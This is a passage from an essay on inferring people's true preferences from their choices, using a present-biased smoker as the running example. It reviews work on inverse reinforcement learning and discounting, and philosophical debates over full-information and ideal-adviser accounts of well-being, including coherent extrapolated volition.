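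A sensible account of the person needs more detail, because it must include how far each choice departs from what the person wants, and why. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this bias for each product and each person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone who always prefers the simplest explanation would choose one of the strange accounts instead.

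They conjecture, but don't prove, that every sensible account is much more complex than the strange pairs, partly because people disagree about what is rational, as they do over Allais's gambles. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any extra code in any reasonable programming language, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether the smoker likes or hates cigarettes.

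### Knowing the discount curve is not enough

One might reply that nobody seriously thinks smokers are anti-rational, and that psychologists already know a good deal about how people discount. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers an observer who knows far more than any psychologist. This observer has unlimited data and knows the person's exact discount curve, how random their choices are and how their actions affect the world.

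The observer also knows how the person deals with their own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate illustrate the possibilities with someone who can join a gym (worth −1), exercise one period later (worth −16) and enjoy a benefit one period after that (worth 30). The person divides the value of anything t periods away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

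A naive agent joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join. A resolute agent keeps to their initial preferences, so they join and exercise.

Skalse and Abate show exactly what the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents leaves unknown. Choices depend only on how the options in a situation compare, so raising or lowering the value of every option in that situation by the same amount doesn't change the person's behaviour. This is also true of exponential discounters, but it becomes a serious problem when the observer wants to know what the person would choose with a different discount curve. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment, for any reward function there is another that produces identical behaviour but a different best course of action under exponential discounting. This holds for all three types of agent, unless the exponential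 curve matches the person's own curve over the first period.

The present-biased smoker shows how this can happen. With the cigarette in hand, they prefer smoking to abstaining by 1 unit, since 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1. Another smoker with the same β of 0.6, who gets 2.2 units of pleasure and 2 units of harm, also prefers smoking by 1 unit, since 2.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 1. If both choose with the same degree of randomness, they smoke equally often. But if we remove the bias by setting β to 1, the original smoker should abstain, because 10 is less than 15, and the other should smoke, because 2.2 is more than 2. If one of them flushed the packet beforehand, we could conclude that this was the original smoker only if we assumed that flushing it gave them no pleasure in itself.

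This is a problem for anyone who purifies preferences by the long-run criterion, which requires this calculation. Economists can get further by restricting what the rewards may depend on. For instance, they might assume that a family history of lung disease makes smoking more harmful without changing the pleasure of today's cigarette. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that such assumptions usually make it possible to recover β and δ for sophisticated people. But the estimates are imprecise, because the assumptions don't capture preference reversals well. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, recovers sophisticated people's utilities as well, in a model with a final period.

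### Doughnuts, temptation and human judges

Some researchers accept that they need assumptions and ask whether realistic ones give sensible answers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, were partly concerned with people who smoke every day while wishing to quit. They wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. It starts with a range of possible combinations of these and gives more weight to those that make the observed behaviour more likely.

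They tested it on simple stories about choosing lunch. Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A program that allowed only for random error would have trouble explaining either route. Their program could explain both by treating Alice as naive and Beth as sophisticated, with each preferring the café but tempted by doughnuts. It could also explain Beth's route by a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop on the way was open.

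In one test, someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. A standard program would infer that this person preferred doughnuts. The new program gave a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought so. The human figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. In another test, where the judges didn't know what the person believed, they explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation.

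The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's strange pairs because it models only people whose choices range from completely random to perfect pursuit of what they want, so none of them is anti-rational. This restriction is reasonable, but the researchers imposed it rather than deriving it from the data. Agreement with human judges shows that the program's assumptions resemble ours, but both could be wrong about the person eating the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority.

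### Learning the biases from data

A researcher could try to learn biases from behaviour instead of choosing a list of them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents moving around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent turned rewards into moves, then used it to infer the rewards from the moves. They scored the inferred rewards by calculating how much of the available reward someone would get by acting perfectly on them.

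They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. Because this still leaves the problem of the minus signs, they also tried two further assumptions. One was that they knew the rewards in some tasks, and the other was that the agent was close to optimal. To apply the latter, they first trained the network on an optimal agent and then let it adjust. These were the results for a naive hyperbolic discounter:

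| Further assumption | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is exactly optimal | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Rewards are known in some tasks | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| None | 2.6% | 71.1% |

Without further assumptions, the network predicted the agent's moves best but recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted. The share of reward was 2.6 per cent for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with the agent. A model could likewise predict every cigarette a person smokes and be just as wrong about whether that person wants to smoke.

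Learning the biases did help when the researchers made one of the further assumptions. Averaged over the twelve kinds of agent, it raised the share of reward to between 86 and 90 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when they assumed an optimal agent and 80 per cent when they assumed a merely noisy one. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and Shah and colleagues judged that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their assumption that biases stay the same across tasks is also doubtful for real people, who may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

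People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what we can infer then depends on how we think they learn. If we assume only that their choices become nearly as good as the best available, we can discover which option is best for them but not how much better it is. If we assume that they choose better options more often, in a fixed mathematical proportion, and that their estimates of the rewards become accurate, we can also recover how much better one option is than another. An agency needs to know this when deciding how much lost enjoyment to count.

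### Evidence other than choices

The time people take to choose provides some information beyond the choice itself, since they tend to hesitate when two options seem nearly equal. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that adding response times to choice data raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90 per cent of 100 agents. But researchers who use response times this way have to assume a model of how they relate to preference.

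Learning people's preferences by asking them also requires a model of how they answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of comparing two short clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Someone who judges only what happens during each clip should prefer the first, since the scrape is the only damage. Someone who judges how well the driver is acting should prefer the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of the second kind are enough to recover rewards that lead to the right behaviour, while unlimited answers of the first kind sometimes aren't. Similarly, when a smoker says that they want to quit, we have to decide whether they are describing their own wishes or what they think a sensible person would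 do.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could reveal more than their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what the parts of the program stand for, and that is much harder to know for a brain.

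### Facts about the person and judgements about bias

Not all of the assumptions that an observer has to add are value judgements, although Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative" because no amount of behaviour can establish them. Whether a smoker believes the harm is 9 or 15 is a fact about the smoker, and so is whether Alice wants Bob's money. The assumption that people generally try to get what they want is also a claim about how they work, not about how they should live. We probably couldn't understand anyone's words or actions without it. The assumption doesn't require the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise, since someone can pursue what they want without a complete and consistent ranking.

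Even a perfect brain scan could not show that the weight of 0.6 is a mistake. It could show that a smoker believes the harm is 15 and gives it a weight of 0.6 only when a cigarette is in hand, which would tell us that the smoker is present-biased and not misinformed or steadily impatient.

Researchers judge whether discounting is a preference or a bias when they decide where to put it in their models. Evans and colleagues look for a person's undiscounted preferences, so they treat all discounting as something to remove. Economists who use the long-run criterion remove β and keep δ. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) infer preferences from the choices that language models make in games about shared resources. They treat the discount factor as a departure from those preferences, along with limited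 planning and occasional random choices. A model they fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, which is evidence that it captures something stable. But the model would have made the same predictions if they had called the discount factor a preference.

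## Whether full correction leads to one answer

Suppose we could read a smoker's brain, agreed on what counts as a bias, and corrected everything that needed correcting. Several philosophers doubt that there would be a single answer, even in principle, to what the smoker would then prefer.

### Living every life first

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), starts from the claim that people can judge some lives only by living them. Someone can learn the hours and salary of a job from a description, but perhaps not what it is like to be a parent or to have a religious faith. L. A. Paul later argued similarly in *Becoming a Vampire* that many big personal decisions are like deciding whether to become a vampire, because people can't assess beforehand what the new life would be like.

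If Sobel is right, a fully informed person would have to live every life open to them before comparing any. They could live them one after another, but each life would change the person who lived the next. Sobel later gave the example of first kisses. Someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone.

The person could instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. They would then come to each life fresh, but comparing the lives at the end would still be a problem. Remembering a life of faith among a hundred lives without it is very different from having the faith. Sobel thinks the person who remembers everything may see things too differently from the people who lived those lives to judge the lives properly.

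*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, sets out three more of Sobel's objections. The memories might drive the person mad. The person might also decide that their ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives if we had severe brain damage. And since a person's outlook changes over the years, each date would have a different informed self. These selves might disagree, and choosing one date seems arbitrary.

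One reply is that an informed person doesn't have to adopt the verdict of everyone they might become. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give him any. Similarly, an informed smoker should know how much they will crave a cigarette later, but they can know this without wanting one now. The reply is persuasive about addiction, where we have other reasons to distrust the addict's verdict, but less persuasive about religious faith, since a believer would say that the outsider is missing something.

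*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* avoids the need for a single judge. It holds that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Lin similarly holds that pineapple is good for Sobel if he would want it while eating it. But we would still have to compare the contentment of possible selves with quite different tastes, which is about as hard as comparing two people.

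In 2009 Sobel still described informed-desire theories as the most plausible available. A defender could use his ice-cream test to deal with the effects of order. The taster prefers vanilla if it wins whichever flavour comes first, but may have no settled preference if the winner depends on the order.

### An adviser with a different character

Even if someone could compare all these lives, the actual person might have no reason to care about the result. Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that full information can break this connection.

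Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her informed self must empathise with them. But if the actual woman lacks empathy, she may be unmoved to learn that an empathetic version of her would want her to be more tactful. Likewise, if someone hates chocolate, an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self's desire for a chocolate pie gives them no reason to order one.

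Rosati also doubts that the informed self is possible. Suppose the woman is deciding whether to become more sympathetic or to stay resolutely obtuse. Either choice will change what she is able to appreciate, unlike a choice between ice cream flavours. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to switch between the two characters so easily that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows how puzzling such an adviser would be but doesn't prove that one couldn't exist.

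Railton's adviser avoids part of the problem because he recommends things to the actual person instead of choosing for himself. If he loves chocolate but knows that the actual person hates it, he need not recommend the pie. But whether he recommends tact may depend on how much he cares about the friends, and he and the woman differ in how much they care about them.

Shemmer gives a similar example, in which the informed self goes through a religious conversion. His information makes the conversion reasonable but doesn't require it. He now wants his actual self to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. If the informed self, as adviser, may recommend only what he could justify to someone the actual self has good reason to trust, he can't recommend conversion, but he can still pass on what he knows about lung disease.

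In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder has a reason to listen to her kinder self. This reply doesn't cover a woman who is happy to be blunt. Beaulieu also argues that the changes needed to become fully informed would be beneficial, but a theory can't assume this if it is meant to define what benefits people.

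Rosati is not entirely sure of her first argument. Shemmer reports that she accepts that an informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want more information. A smoker who wonders how bad lung disease would be has such a concern, but the blunt woman may not.

### The same facts in words and pictures

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, raises a different problem with Brandt's procedure. It requires a person to bring the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, but people can represent the same fact in different ways, and how they represent it affects what they want.

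Velleman discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the job would require an hour's drive each way. The professor could picture himself in a hot car behind a lorry, think of the drive as the only time when nobody can interrupt him, or calculate that he would spend 400 hours on the road over 200 working days a year. All three are accurate, but the first might put him off the job and the second might attract him to it. Such differences can be large, as shown by the experiment in which people's choices depended on whether a programme was described as "saving" 200 of 600 people or letting 400 "die".

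Even if the professor makes every representation vivid, he still has to choose which one to use. Using them all doesn't solve the problem, since he would have to take them in some order and give some more attention than others. He could rule out the misleading ones, as Sobel's defence of idealisation suggests. If the traffic usually moves, picturing the hot car behind the lorry gives him a poor impression of an ordinary day. But a drive can be both tedious and private, so more than one representation may survive, and if the two jobs are otherwise close, his preference may depend on which he uses. The choice of representation matters much less in other cases. For example, it is hard to think of an accurate representation of emphysema that would make anyone want it.

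### Facts that upset the person who learns them

Full information could also damage the judgement it is supposed to improve. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that people's judgements about their own good might keep changing as they learned more. Allan Gibbard raised a related worry in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Someone vividly aware of what was happening in every diner's stomach might lose all desire to eat in company, but that doesn't mean dinner with friends is bad for them.

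Murphy quotes Sobel's more general version of this objection, that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a friendship may matter to us partly because we have time for only a few. Someone who had lived thousands of lives might not see the point of any one friendship.

The best reply is to limit the information to what bears on the choice, which could mean only facts that help the person foresee what the options will be like and what they will lead to. If any fact that would change what the person wants were included, the contents of people's stomachs would count. But people seldom think about digestion at dinner, so dwelling on it would give a less accurate idea of the evening. Frightening facts about lung disease do count, because the smoker may have to live with the disease.

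Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much as the person was capable of knowing. She speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which people are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Preferences formed under these conditions are close to the informed preferences that Fumagalli defends in place of ideal ones.

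Loeb warns against going further and counting only the science of the person's own day. A smoker in 1920 could not have learned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but the cancer was just as bad for them. The limit should therefore depend on how much a human mind can take in, whether or not anyone has yet discovered the facts.

With that limit, an actual person could at least have an informed preference. The preference still might not be unique, because it could depend on the order in which the person learns things and how they picture them.

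### Two careers and a smoking habit

Suppose a young smoker is choosing between teaching and music, and has three good ways to become informed. They could try teaching for a year, then music for a year, and then decide. They could do the same in the opposite order. Or they could instead spend several weeks talking to teachers, musicians and people with lung disease.

They also learn the facts about smoking, and each time they conclude that the habit would bring 10 units of pleasure and 15 units of harm over their life. For now, suppose they count later harm in full. The table gives the value they would place on each life afterwards.

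| Life | Teaching tried first | Music tried first | Conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, without smoking | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| Teaching, with smoking | 55 | 65 | 59 |
| Music, without smoking | 62 | 60 | 62 |
| Music, with smoking | 57 | 55 | 57 |

After trying both careers, the smoker prefers whichever they tried last. After the conversations, they slightly prefer teaching. If we can't fault any of these procedures, there is no fact about which career the smoker would prefer once fully informed. But we can keep the comparisons on which the procedures agree. Let P be the set of acceptable procedures. Then

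x ≻ y if and only if the person would prefer x to y after every procedure in P

where x ≻ y means that x is better for the person than y. If neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x, the two are unranked.

In this example, not smoking is better than smoking in either career. Teaching without smoking is also better than music with smoking, by 60 to 57, 70 to 55 and 64 to 57. The two careers are unranked. So are music without smoking and teaching with smoking, because music without smoking scores higher in one column (62 to 55) and lower in another (60 to 65). The smoker therefore makes a mistake by continuing to smoke, but not by choosing either career.

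This partial ranking can't contain a cycle as long as each procedure gives a consistent ranking, because if every procedure puts x above y and y above z, every procedure also puts x above z. The partial ranking uses only the order within each column, so we don't have to know whether a unit means the same after two different procedures. Decision theorists similarly represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one, as in *The shape of incomplete preferences*.

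The definition has the same form as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion but uses procedures instead of circumstances of choice. Adding a procedure can therefore remove comparisons but never create one, just as adding a circumstance can in their criterion.

Disagreement about careers doesn't lead to disagreement about smoking here, because smoking lowers the total by 5 units in every column and in both careers. It could if the two choices affected each other. Suppose the smoker tries music last and finds that sharing cigarettes with the band is worth another 6 units. In that column, music with smoking rises from 57 to 63, above the 62 for music without smoking. Smoking and abstaining are then unranked for a musician, though a teacher should still abstain.

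So the arguments about order and representation are a serious problem for a theory meant to rank every possible life. But they count against a particular claim, such as the claim that this smoker would be better off quitting, only if a different order or representation would reverse it.

### A vote among informed selves

Someone who wants a complete ranking could let the informed selves vote. The post by crazy88 and a co-author considers voting as a way to rescue "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that advanced AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". If the AI has to work this out for each person first, the proposal faces most of the same objections as Railton's theory. However, it is meant to help an AI find out what is good for people, not to define it, so an approximate answer may be enough.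 Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to rely on such wishes where they converge, which resembles a partial ranking.

The voting version draws on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, who develop from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them form a parliament where they vote and trade. This spares any single self from having to live every life, but it means that no member knows what all the lives are like. The post also concedes that if most paths lead to madness, choosing members at random could produce a parliament that is mostly mad.

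The result depends on which selves get a vote. In the example above, teaching beats music by two votes to one. If we added two more selves who had tried music last and preferred it, music would win by three to two. A vote would give the smoker an answer, but it would hardly show that they had preferred music all along.

### What makes a procedure acceptable

The partial ranking also depends on which procedures we count. Hypnosis and head injuries change what people want, and if we counted them, almost nothing would be ranked. Subjectivists can exclude them on the ground that neither gives a person a more accurate impression of the options. They can't exclude them for failing to detect an independent good, because Enoch's dilemma rules out that answer.

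Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a harder case, a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, then read it and regard it as a revelation. We can't decide from the novel's accuracy alone whether a fully informed altruist should have read it.

We could let people decide which procedures to trust. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that requirements such as full information, rational reflection and freedom from pressure are meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences should count. A smoker might trust what they think after a good night's sleep more than what they think after three drinks. But as Carlsmith notes, people can be as torn about procedures as they are about careers, and some would choose a procedure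 that kept them ignorant. Asking which procedure they would choose if they were idealised is circular, because we would first need a procedure for idealising them. This test is also too easy to pass, since brainwashing could make people approve of having been brainwashed.

Carlsmith concludes that people can't always be trying to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves by choosing. This seems right about the smoker's choice between the two careers, where there is no hidden preference left to find and the smoker has to decide. It is less convincing about the smoking habit, because all three procedures give the same answer there.

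A reasonable minimum requirement is that a procedure makes the person's forecast of the options more accurate and that the person accepts it both before and after. This rules out the novel for an altruist who would refuse to read it. It also rules out some procedures that would improve people. The requirement assumes that accuracy matters, but few smokers would deny that it matters in predicting what will happen to their lungs.

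Suppose the smoker has the same conversations but discounts the later harm to 0.6 of its full weight, so smoking adds 1 unit in either career instead of taking away 5. If the career scores stay the same, the four lives are worth 64, 65, 62 and 63, in the order of the table. Adding this procedure to the other three leaves smoking and not smoking unranked in both careers. The only remaining ranking puts teaching without smoking above music with smoking, and under the new procedure the margin is only 64 to 63.

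The steadily impatient smoker's procedure passes both parts of the test, because their forecast of the illness is accurate and they accept the weight of 0.6 before and after. They might reject the three procedures that count the harm in full. If only procedures with the lower weight remained, smoking would be better for them in either career. To avoid this result, we would have to show that caring less about later harm is a mistake in itself, as temporal neutralists argue.

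We can ask a present-biased smoker what they prefer in advance or when the cigarette is in hand, and the forecast can be equally accurate both times. If the smoker sides with whichever preference they have at the moment, they don't lastingly accept either procedure, and we can't rank the two. But smokers who consistently regret smoking accept the advance answer both before and after a cigarette, and reject it only while they are holding one. For them, asking in advance has the better claim, and it favours abstaining.

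The dispute about discounting affects the answer in this example only because the pleasure and the harm are close in size. If the habit would do 30 units of harm, a smoker who gave that harm a weight of 0.6 would count it as 18, still more than the 10 units of pleasure. Quitting would then be better by all four procedures, whether or not discounting is a mistake.
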